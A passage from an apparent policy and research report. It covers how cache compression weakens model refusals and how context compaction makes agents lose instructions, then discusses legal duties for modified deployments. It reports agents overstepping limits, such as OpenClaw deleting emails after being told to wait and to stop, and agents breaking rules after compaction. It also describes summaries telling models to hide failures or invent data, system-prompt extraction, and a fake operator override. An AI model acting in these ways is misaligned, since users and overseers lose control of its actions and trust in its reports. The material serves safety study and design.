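| Mistral, 7 billion | −16 points | −12 points |

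GGUF, a family of formats popular on private computers, did better. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in versions with five or more bits per weight. The same was true of the six 4-bit versions, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the difference. However, one of those six failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

The dispute over scoring also affects these figures. A judge model's count of refusals fell by at most 51 points for GPTQ, while the direct measure in the table shows 68. Kadadekar also found that the versions that lost most refusals began the remaining ones in more varied ways, which makes keyword counts less reliable. However, when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, no case came off the list of dangerous ones, so the losses are real, though their exact size is uncertain.

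Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign inside the models. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. That direction hardly changed under quantisation, with a similarity above 0.97 out of 1 in every version, including those that had stopped refusing. For now, a host has to send a compressed model harmful requests and read the answers to find out whether it still refuses.

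Other work finds smaller or less regular effects. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits. This spread was wider than any change from quantisation, although two of the five became substantially worse at 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out that quantisation can also make a model refuse more often, including when a request is harmless but sounds harmful. Kejia Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Xu's team cites, however, found consistent losses across 66 quantised versions.

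Further safety training before compression may make a model's refusals more robust. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that quantisation and small random changes to the weights both made attacks on Llama-3-8B more successful, particularly with 4-bit weights and intermediate results. A short second stage of safety training, designed to make the model withstand such changes, made attacks less successful in most of these settings. However, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantises it, so safety tests of the original may not show how the quantised version behaves.

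### How far this applies to frontier agents

Larger models in the same family generally kept more of their refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model lost 0.2% of its refusals, while the 7-billion model lost 90.3%. Mistral's 24-billion model lost none, while its 7-billion model lost 15.2%. But Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters, lost 10.6%, far more than the much smaller Gemma. Larger size is somewhat reassuring for the largest commercial models, but how a model's training and design arrange its channels also seems to matter. The experiments did not include recent designs that store one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values, and these could behave differently.

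A smaller concern is that Xu and colleagues mostly simulated compression by rounding the numbers and converting them straight back to 16 bits. When they stored Qwen's cache in real 8-bit integers, the same single request out of 19 flipped as in the simulation, and with real 4-bit storage all 19 flipped. The simulation was a good guide here, but the vLLM test shows that it has to match the exact format a host uses.

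The short prompts are a more serious limit. Most of these tests consist of one harmful request and one reply. Xu and colleagues added up to 8,192 tokens of filler and found no steady increase in flips, while in Chen and colleagues' eviction tests the change in wording appeared only with long filler. Agents work with contexts many times longer, in which a harmful aim may emerge over dozens of steps that each look ordinary. In a multi-turn test, 4-bit caching flipped 75% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals and none of Mistral-7B's, but results from two small chat models are weak evidence about an agent that has been working for hours.

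Commercial hosts rarely publish how they store their caches, so outsiders can't tell which of these results applies to a given service. A careful host would probably avoid the 2-bit and 3-bit settings where refusals collapse, because those settings also damage ordinary work. Smaller losses would be harder to notice. The 0.2% rate for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model is one flipped request out of 514, a sample too small to rule out a true rate of about 1%. If a service received 100,000 requests a day that it should refuse, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 more harmful answers a day. Filters might stop some of them. A host could also look for such losses by running several thousand test requests before each change to the cache.

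## Experiments on instructions lost in long and shortened contexts

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to an email inbox and asked which messages it would archive or delete. Her request ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

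The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortened the agent's context, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue called trusting the test a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

Yue's account is good evidence that an agent in ordinary use can act against an explicit instruction, because a screenshot shows both the agent's commands and Yue's attempts to stop it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the posts don't include the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch said it could not verify what happened to the inbox and suggested that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for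 the test inbox.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who pointed out that OpenClaw's software has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages were longer, so the software may have treated them as ordinary conversation.

Two public databases list the incident, but neither adds independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rests on one press report, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. A single case also can't show how often this happens, so researchers have to repeat it under controlled conditions to find out.

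### Recreating the deleted inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar task 100 times. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not give it permission to delete anything.

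No agent deleted an email before compaction, but 30 of the 100 did afterwards. The instruction remained in 25 of the summaries. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible. However, the main comparison has no sessions in which an agent received "continue" with its full history, so the message itself may account for some of the deletions.

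Restating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some agents may still have deleted emails because the summary had altered their task. One summary changed it from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which contradicted the restated instruction.

### Removing a rule and putting it back

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested rules whose violation a program can detect. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then the user asks for something the rule forbids. The program reads the agent's final action and checks, for example, the recipient's address. Seven models each attempted nine of these tasks three times per condition.

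When the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never included the rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so one compaction removed about two-thirds of the rule's effect.

DeepSeek's model broke the rules more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than when it had never seen the rules (10 of 27). Chen suggests that the summaries made the forbidden task look like ordinary unfinished work, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

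Whether the rule survived made all the difference. On five of the models, Chen had a judge model check each shortened context for the rule. The agents broke it in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had gone. (These totals include runs in which Chen had planted text to make the loss more likely.)

This comparison doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because a summary that omits a rule may be worse in other ways too. To test the cause, Chen edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored the rule and changed nothing else. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule when given the full context of 5,900 tokens, so session length doesn't explain the result, although 5,900 tokens is short for an agent.

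Another experiment separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summary, it broke the rule about half the time. In COMEM and similar designs, a second, smaller model writes the summaries, so these designs need testing with the exact pair of models the host will use.

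Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points. The average rise was only 6 points for actions that models often refuse because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, since compaction doesn't change the model's weights. Violations also rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user instruction and by 33 when it came from a tool, but not at all when it was in a system message that the harness left intact.

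Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so the 30% figure is probably too high for many real agents. With a 300-word limit, summaries kept 88% of the rules, and agents broke the rules in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, summaries kept 23%, and violations rose to 28%. But long runs go through compaction repeatedly, and in a separate test violations rose to 78% after four rounds.

### How many instructions survive

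In a larger-scale test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, usually in the first user message, and had a judge model check whether each one survived compaction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived.

The setup partly explains that low figure. One method keeps only the last five turns, so it can't retain an instruction from the first turn. Some of the contexts also join more than a hundred separate conversations, so a summary could reasonably omit an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable. A second test, which avoids this problem, uses 126 instructions that people wrote in real reports of software problems, along with the records of the agents that fixed them. No method kept more than 28.6% of these instructions.

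Summarisers kept instructions far less often when transcripts were longer. On one set of agent transcripts, the best retention rates were around 90% at 10,000 tokens, but no open-weight summariser reached 40% at 100,000. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped a little, raising one summariser's rate from 24% to 38%.

Stronger models do better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it can't see. It must not copy the original, submit work derived from it, or use the internet.

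On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness explicitly instructed the models to include constraints. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have been left by the tenth. The slower decline probably reflects differences between models, since some keep restating the rules while others lose them at once. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules from 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of half a rule per summary and never omitted all three.

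Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, and found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge model.

| Test | What the agent had to remember | Share kept after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | Wait for approval | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, inserted instructions | One user instruction | 17% on average |
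| Wang and colleagues, software reports | Instructions in the original report | 28.6% at best |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | Three rules against cheating | About 69% at the first compaction |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | All the user's constraints | 81% |

The last row is probably the best guide to current coding agents, because the sessions, users and summaries were all real. The other rows are more relevant to hosts that use small open-weight models to save money. Even 81% is a poor rate for instructions like Yue's, where losing the instruction once can do lasting damage.

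### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

Salle and colleagues forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest setting and no more than about twice at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive, scoring about 0.60 on replicating research papers at the higher settings and 0.38 at the lowest.

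The scores can stay level because these agents save their work in files. After a compaction, an agent can reread its code and work out what remains to be done. But the code doesn't record an instruction to stay off the internet, so once the summary omits that instruction, the agent can't look it up.

The real sessions fit this explanation. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A host that chose its compaction settings by task score would see almost none of this loss. For example, Belcak and colleagues' tests of aggressive compaction measured accuracy and cost. Repeating the original task after each compaction should, however, protect any rules in it.

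A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started. An agent may also have no occasion to break a rule it has lost. Chen's 38% comes from sessions that always ended with a forbidden request, and most real sessions don't.

### Summaries that invent instructions

A summary can also contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes two reports from OpenAI about summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, an agent obeyed made-up restrictions in the previous summary. OpenAI also found summaries with instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. It flagged 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reports that better grading during training later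 lowered the rate.

Chu measured how often summaries misstated what an agent was allowed to do, testing two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on office and coding tasks with an exact record of the agent's permissions. On new test tasks, 1.2% of Qwen's summaries contained a false restriction and 0.1% contained a false permission. For gpt-oss, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. In one example, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still described the change as approved.

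To test whether false permissions change what agents do, Chu reran each session from the moment of compaction, replacing the false sentences with neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. When agents had the full history instead of a summary, they took none. Chu combined these results only after seeing them, and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

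For gpt-oss-20b, these figures imply that about three summaries in a thousand would lead to an unauthorised action. Each task included a tempting forbidden action, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But the error has many chances to occur in a run with hundreds of compactions.

False restrictions had a weaker effect. In the test Chu had planned in advance, agents asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 with the false sentences removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of these agents had earlier asked to act on the wrong file or page and been refused. Removing the false restriction still left them without the name of the right file or page. When Chu instead corrected the sentence to state what was allowed, agents asked in only 43 runs.

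### Instructions lost from the cache

After compaction, a user who can open the summary can at least check whether a rule is still there. Checking is harder after eviction, because the harness's records still contain the full text even though the host has deleted some of the text's keys and values.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* tests five eviction methods on a Llama model and a Qwen model. In its main example, the system prompt contains an instruction to keep the prompt secret and a directive about how to answer. The researchers compressed the cache of the system prompt and asked the model to reveal its instructions. As compression increased, the model generally kept following the directive but began to disclose it. At very high compression, it disclosed less because it no longer had enough of the text to repeat.

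The methods affected the two parts differently because they deleted more of the secrecy instruction than of the directive. When the researchers put the directive first, the directive degraded instead, though the pattern did not reverse exactly. StreamingLLM and SnapKV had the strongest bias. K-Norm deleted almost equally from both parts but performed badly because it often chose the wrong tokens.

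The paper proposes two fixes that leave the total compression unchanged. A developer can list words that the host must never evict, or the host can delete the same share of each instruction. Both reduced disclosure, and the model still followed the directive almost as well. Deleting equal shares is a sensible default, but a rule against deleting data should probably get more protection than a rule about tone, so there is reason to use the list as well.

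These experiments compress a short system prompt in advance, so the same methods might do better or worse on the growing record of a long run.

### Keeping the full history

Keeping the full context avoids these losses, but a long context can change how often agents refuse harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful multi-step tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's summary, but by half according to its detailed results. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

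A lower refusal rate in these tests doesn't necessarily mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast also failed all the harmless tasks, so it could not have carried out harmful ones. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may likewise have come from a general decline in performance, because its success on harmless tasks fell by half. The tests placed random tokens after the task as padding, which is harsher than a real work history. Performance fell more slowly when the padding came first. The models are also old, so the results are better evidence that refusals can change with context length than of how much they change in current agents.

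*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that guard models miss more harmful passages in longer texts. It tested 15 guard configurations on harmful passages hidden in harmless encyclopedia text. On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful passages when the whole text was about 250 words long, but only 25% at 32,000 words. Their accuracy on harmless text stayed about the same.

To find out why, the team filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the text. The best guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, still caught 69% in the longest texts, while WildGuard-7B caught almost nothing.

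Splitting the text into pieces and checking each one separately improved the average for six guards by 22%. An agent's host can similarly check each new action or tool result as it arrives, but would still need to review the complete record for harm spread over many ordinary-looking steps.

In most of the direct comparisons here, models did better with the full history than with a summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 100,000 tokens, models usually followed instructions better without compaction, and Chu's agents took no unauthorised actions in the 120 full-history runs. But Chen cites research by Gamage in which models broke prohibitions more often as a conversation grew, even without compaction. Beyond a few hundred thousand tokens, an agent with a short context and an intact list of rules might well be safer than one with the full history, but none of these experiments compared the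 two.

### Repairs

Salle and colleagues' results show that a summariser can lose rules even when asked to keep them. Keeping the rules separate from the summary is more reliable. In Chen's method, constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Wang and colleagues instead use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list the instructions in the user's messages, and the harness attaches this list to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions.

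| Repair | Measure | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the instruction once | Sessions with unauthorised deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Pinning the rule | Runs that broke the rule | 30% | 0% |
| Separate list of user instructions | Correct choices on test questions | About 54% | 93–96% |

Chen's rules averaged 47 tokens, so pinning one and rereading it on each of 200 turns would cost less than half a cent at GPT-6.2 Astra's cached price. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was only in the ordinary context.

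Pinning has three main limits. Someone has to state the rule as a sentence, which is difficult if the user never expressed the expectation. The model also has to obey the rule, and the 13 deletions after a restated instruction show that it may not if the summary contradicts the rule. Finally, the model can't reliably tell who wrote a piece of text. When Chen added a fake operator message stating that it replaced the pinned rules, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's own lowered the rate only to 10%.

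Better wording can reduce invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt with an explanation that only the rules or the user's request can require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

Sandboxes and hooks already enforce some rules whatever the summary contains. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness also record approvals, and how many times the agent has used each one, in a store the agent can't change. If a summary wrongly described a withdrawn approval as valid, the harness would check its record and block the action. After each compaction, a model would check the summary for every pinned rule, and the harness would block or repair a summary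 that lacked one. The harness can also hold actions that can't be undone in a queue until a person or an automated system has checked them.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a version of this design on 240 runs with deliberate faults, and its records showed violations that didn't appear in ordinary logs. The test measured detection more than prevention, and it doesn't show how often the controls would stop a real agent from doing damage. But a harness that accepts deletions only with a recorded approval would block a deletion caused by a forgotten instruction, provided the agent has no other way to reach the emails.

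Few agents seem to have such protection. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

In Yue's case, the harness could have shown the proposed deletions as one list and waited for a single approval, which would have taken less time than approving each command. Software is less useful for enforcing instructions such as "keep the changes small", because a program can't easily decide whether an action complies. In real sessions, summaries often lost instructions about how to work. Many of these are probably just as hard for a program to check, so an agent still needs to have them in its context.

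## Who should carry a model's safety controls into a cheaper deployment

Changing the cache format can weaken a model's refusals, and compaction can delete a user's rules, without anyone intending it. Someone then has to notice the loss and repair it. That could be the model's developer, the company that hosts the model or the company that builds an application on it. O'Neill and colleagues propose that a deployment should inherit the base model's safeguards, but this doesn't settle who should do this work, because "inherit" can mean four things: the weights keep their training, the host restores the filters and monitoring, earlier safety tests still count, or legal duties pass from one company to the next.

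### Four meanings of inheritance

Suppose a small hosting company downloads Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and sells access to it. To serve more customers on each chip, the company stores the cache in the 8-bit e5m2 format.

The weights are unchanged, so the company has inherited all of the model's training, but its customers still don't get the trained behaviour. In Xu and colleagues' server test, this format cut the model's refusals from 99% of harmful requests to 69%. The company could recover most of the lost refusals without using more memory by switching to e4m3, the other 8-bit format.

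The download includes no filters or monitoring, so the company has to add its own. A good filter can make up for some lost refusals. *LongGuard* found that guard models caught an average of 76% of harmful material in short texts. A filter that did as well here would still let through about 7 of the 31 requests that the model now answers, while the original model answered only one without any filter.

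Some earlier safety test results are more likely than others to hold after compression. Compression rarely gives a model new skills, so a finding that the model lacks a dangerous skill probably still holds. A finding that the model refuses to use a skill it has may no longer be true, and the 99% refusal rate is wrong for the e5m2 service. Tests of skill can also go out of date if they used a small token budget, because cheaper runs let people afford larger ones.

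In this example there are hardly any legal duties to pass on. Alibaba trained its Qwen-2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10²³ operations. The EU presumes that a model needs special risk management above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies from 10²⁶. The model falls below both thresholds, although it can still answer harmful requests.

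### EU rules on modified models

For larger models, the EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU. If the model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these duties to modified models. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

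The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle, and gives quantisation and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) as examples. So a developer's duties for its 16-bit model also cover any 4-bit version it offers.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Quantisation uses far less. For a model with 100 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To choose how to round the weights, a company might run 128 sample texts of 2,048 tokens through the model. At two operations per parameter per token, this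 takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, some 64 million times less than the threshold. Evicting or quantising cache entries normally involves no training. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission confirms that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

The compute test is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that a host which destroyed a model's refusals had significantly changed its systemic risk. But the Commission makes heavy modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. Developers of open-weight models can easily foresee that people will quantise them, so by that reasoning the duty to consider quantisation falls on the original developer. This makes some sense, since the developer knows the model best and could test the common formats once for everyone, but it can't control which format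 a host chooses.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), whose safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's recital (b) states that a risk assessment should cover, as far as the provider can foresee, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because both can affect whether safety measures work.

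Measure 1.2 commits providers to running light tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. One suggested trigger is inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs. A cheaper cache could matter here even if it left the model's behaviour unchanged, because users could afford the larger token budgets that made agents better at cyberattacks in AISI's tests. But each provider chooses and justifies its own trigger points, and a provider that defined them by date or development stage might never test a change in how it serves the model.

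Measure 7.6 covers more serious changes. A provider must update its risk report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the model is acceptably safe has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues' examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, in its "propensities" (how it tends to behave) or in the tools and computing power available to it. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the provider must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. A fall in refusals like the one with e5m2 would be a clear change in propensities, but a provider that checked only perplexity and task scores might miss it.

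The Code also has a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The provider can then skip outside evaluation and some reporting. To qualify, it must:

- foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise;
- find that the new model scores no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- know of no difference, for example in design or safety measures, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

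Compressed models will usually pass the benchmark condition, because compression tends to lower scores. A lower score is reassuring about dangerous skills but not about refusals, which can disappear while the skills remain. Whether a compressed model should qualify for the shortcut therefore depends on the last condition. A provider that has never measured refusals could claim to know of no difference, but that defence would be weak because several experiments have found that compressed models can lose refusals, and the Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty.

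The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part of the Code about who is responsible for risk. The roles it describes, such as risk ownership and risk oversight, are within a single provider, so they don't divide responsibility between a developer and an outside host. They could still help a developer that serves its own model, if the engineers who choose the cache format had to consult whoever owns the risk.

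The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

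### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main law on advanced models and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before such a company releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must publish a report on the model. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

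The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts, and then follow that framework. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a 4-bit version needs a new report, and both could be complying with the law.

A host that only compresses someone else's model hasn't trained a frontier model, so these duties don't apply to it. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A compressed model that no longer refuses requests for help with biological weapons could pose such a risk, but one that empties a user's inbox would not. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was worded more broadly. Its definition of a modification included removing a model's safeguards against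 misuse, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version instead follows California's definition of covered models, which doesn't mention distillation. If so, a small distilled model is covered only if its own training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and few people would train a small model that heavily. Enforcement begins in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

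| Change | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| A developer quantises its own model | Same model, so its duties continue | The developer's own framework determines whether it must publish a new report |
| Another company quantises the weights or cache | That company almost never becomes a provider | No duties for that company |
| Another company distils a smaller model | Its own training counts, but the larger model's training doesn't | Covered only above 10²⁶ operations |

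From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Its recommendations could address compressed and distilled versions.

### Developers' frameworks and licences

SB 53 relies on developers' own frameworks, so it matters what prompts a new assessment under them. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic reassessed a model when it was notably more capable than the last one tested, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. "Notably more capable" meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better methods. These triggers are reasonable for detecting new dangerous skills, but compression alone would never meet the capability trigger, because a compressed model usually has slightly weaker skills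 than the original. A developer could add a trigger based on changes in refusals.

A licence can set conditions for companies that have no other dealings with the developer, but common licences do little to preserve refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the model, though people who distribute a modified copy must mark the files they changed. A host that sells access over the internet doesn't distribute a copy, so it needn't disclose that it has quantised the model. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 bans intentionally removing safety measures, but that doesn't cover a host that accidentally loses refusals by choosing the wrong cache format.

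Developers could write stricter licences. The European Commission's guidance allows open-source licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate. A developer can also require anyone who passes on a modified version to use the same terms. A rule that every host must test refusals would be harder to fit within this guidance, because it would also apply to harmless uses. The developer would also have to find hosts that broke the rule and take them to court, with little to gain.

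### Who should have the duty

Customers shouldn't lose protection because their host wanted to save memory. That is a reason to carry over every control, but it would be more practical to require equal protection and let the host decide how to provide it. A developer serving a cheaper version of its own model can easily keep the same filters and account checks, but an outside host can't copy a developer's private filters. Some controls may also not be worth copying exactly, such as refusals that block legitimate security work. In recital (f), Samwald and colleagues similarly welcome more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety. The host would still have to test its deployment to show that protection is equal.

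One position is that hosts should retest every serving configuration, meaning each combination of model, compression method and settings. The evidence supports some retesting, because two formats with the same number of bits had very different effects on the same model. But a host with 20 models and three cache formats would have 60 configurations to test. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most full evaluations. If one person worked full-time for that long on each evaluation at $120 an hour, the labour would cost $19,200 per configuration and about $1.2 million for all 60. A large host could afford this, but a small one would probably stop offering cheaper formats or ignore the rule.

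Open weights make such a rule easier to enforce against commercial hosts. A regulator, customer or competitor can download the original weights, run them with a 16-bit cache, buy access to the host's service and compare the answers. With a closed model, only the developer and those it gives access to can make that comparison. Outsiders cannot check a privately run copy under any rule.

One advantage of placing the duty on hosts and application builders is that they make the relevant choices. The host chooses the cache format and can see accounts. The application builder usually decides when to compact, what to put in the summary and which actions need approval. A perfect cache would not have saved Yue's emails if compaction had already removed the instruction, so it makes sense to divide the duty by who chose each setting. Small hosts would still need help with testing, and a person who runs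 a model at home has no separate host to hold responsible.

EU law assigns some duties to those who build AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Even then, an ordinary email agent would probably not count as high-risk.

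Mei and colleagues would leave efficiency methods unrestricted and rely on controls in the surrounding system. A more hands-off approach would regulate only what people do with AI. Fraud is illegal regardless of the model's cache format, and laws against it cost small hosts nothing. These laws also apply to people who run open-weight models privately, although the authorities still have to catch offenders. The EU's bans on manipulative systems and some kinds of social scoring are similar, and Xinhua reports that their enforcement was also due to begin in August 2026.

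Laws on use are much less helpful with accidents. Yue didn't misuse her agent, and a host that picks e5m2 to save memory has no harmful intent. Market pressure is unlikely to solve the problem either, because customers usually can't see which format a host uses.

| Position | Cost | With open weights | Small hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit every control | Low for the original developer, high for others | Some controls were never released | Can't copy private filters |
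| Fully retest every configuration | About $19,200 each in labour | Outsiders can check commercial hosts | Often unaffordable |
| Duties on hosts and applications | Depends on the duty | Covers identifiable companies | Need shared tests and tools |
| Regulate use only | None for hosts | Applies to private users, if caught | No burden |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating deliberate misuse and the accidental loss of safety controls as one problem. Laws on use are the best of these options for someone who deliberately runs an uncensored model on private hardware, because a duty to test would not affect that person. For accidental losses, whoever chose the setting is the best candidate for that duty, provided a small company could afford the test.

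### What a minimal retest would contain and cost

A short test could screen for the losses found in the experiments, and only configurations that fail would need a full evaluation. A host would run the short test after changing the precision of the weights or cache, the eviction method, or the model or prompt used to write summaries. Turning on prompt caching would not require a retest.

The refusal test would use 1,500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The host would run the compressed model once and the original twice, to see how many answers change by chance. With 1,500 requests, the host has a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip if the true flip rate is 0.2%. A loss as large as the one with e5m2 would be obvious within the first few dozen requests. A trained classifier, not keyword matching, would label the replies, and a person would check a sample. The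 host should switch off its filters for this test, because they could hide a change in the model, and then test them separately.

For long runs, the host would replay 200 recorded sessions of 100,000 tokens each, with and without the saving method. Each session would contain an early rule and end with a request to break it, as in Chen's experiments, so a program could check the result. If no agent broke a rule in 200 sessions, the true rate of rule-breaking would probably be below 1.5%.

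The table prices all model use at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices for fresh input and output, and people's time at $120 an hour. It assumes that short replies average 300 tokens and long sessions produce 3,000 each. A small open-weight model would cost far less to run.

| Part of the test | Cost |
|---|---|
| 6,000 short replies | $77 |
| Automatic labelling of those replies | $31 |
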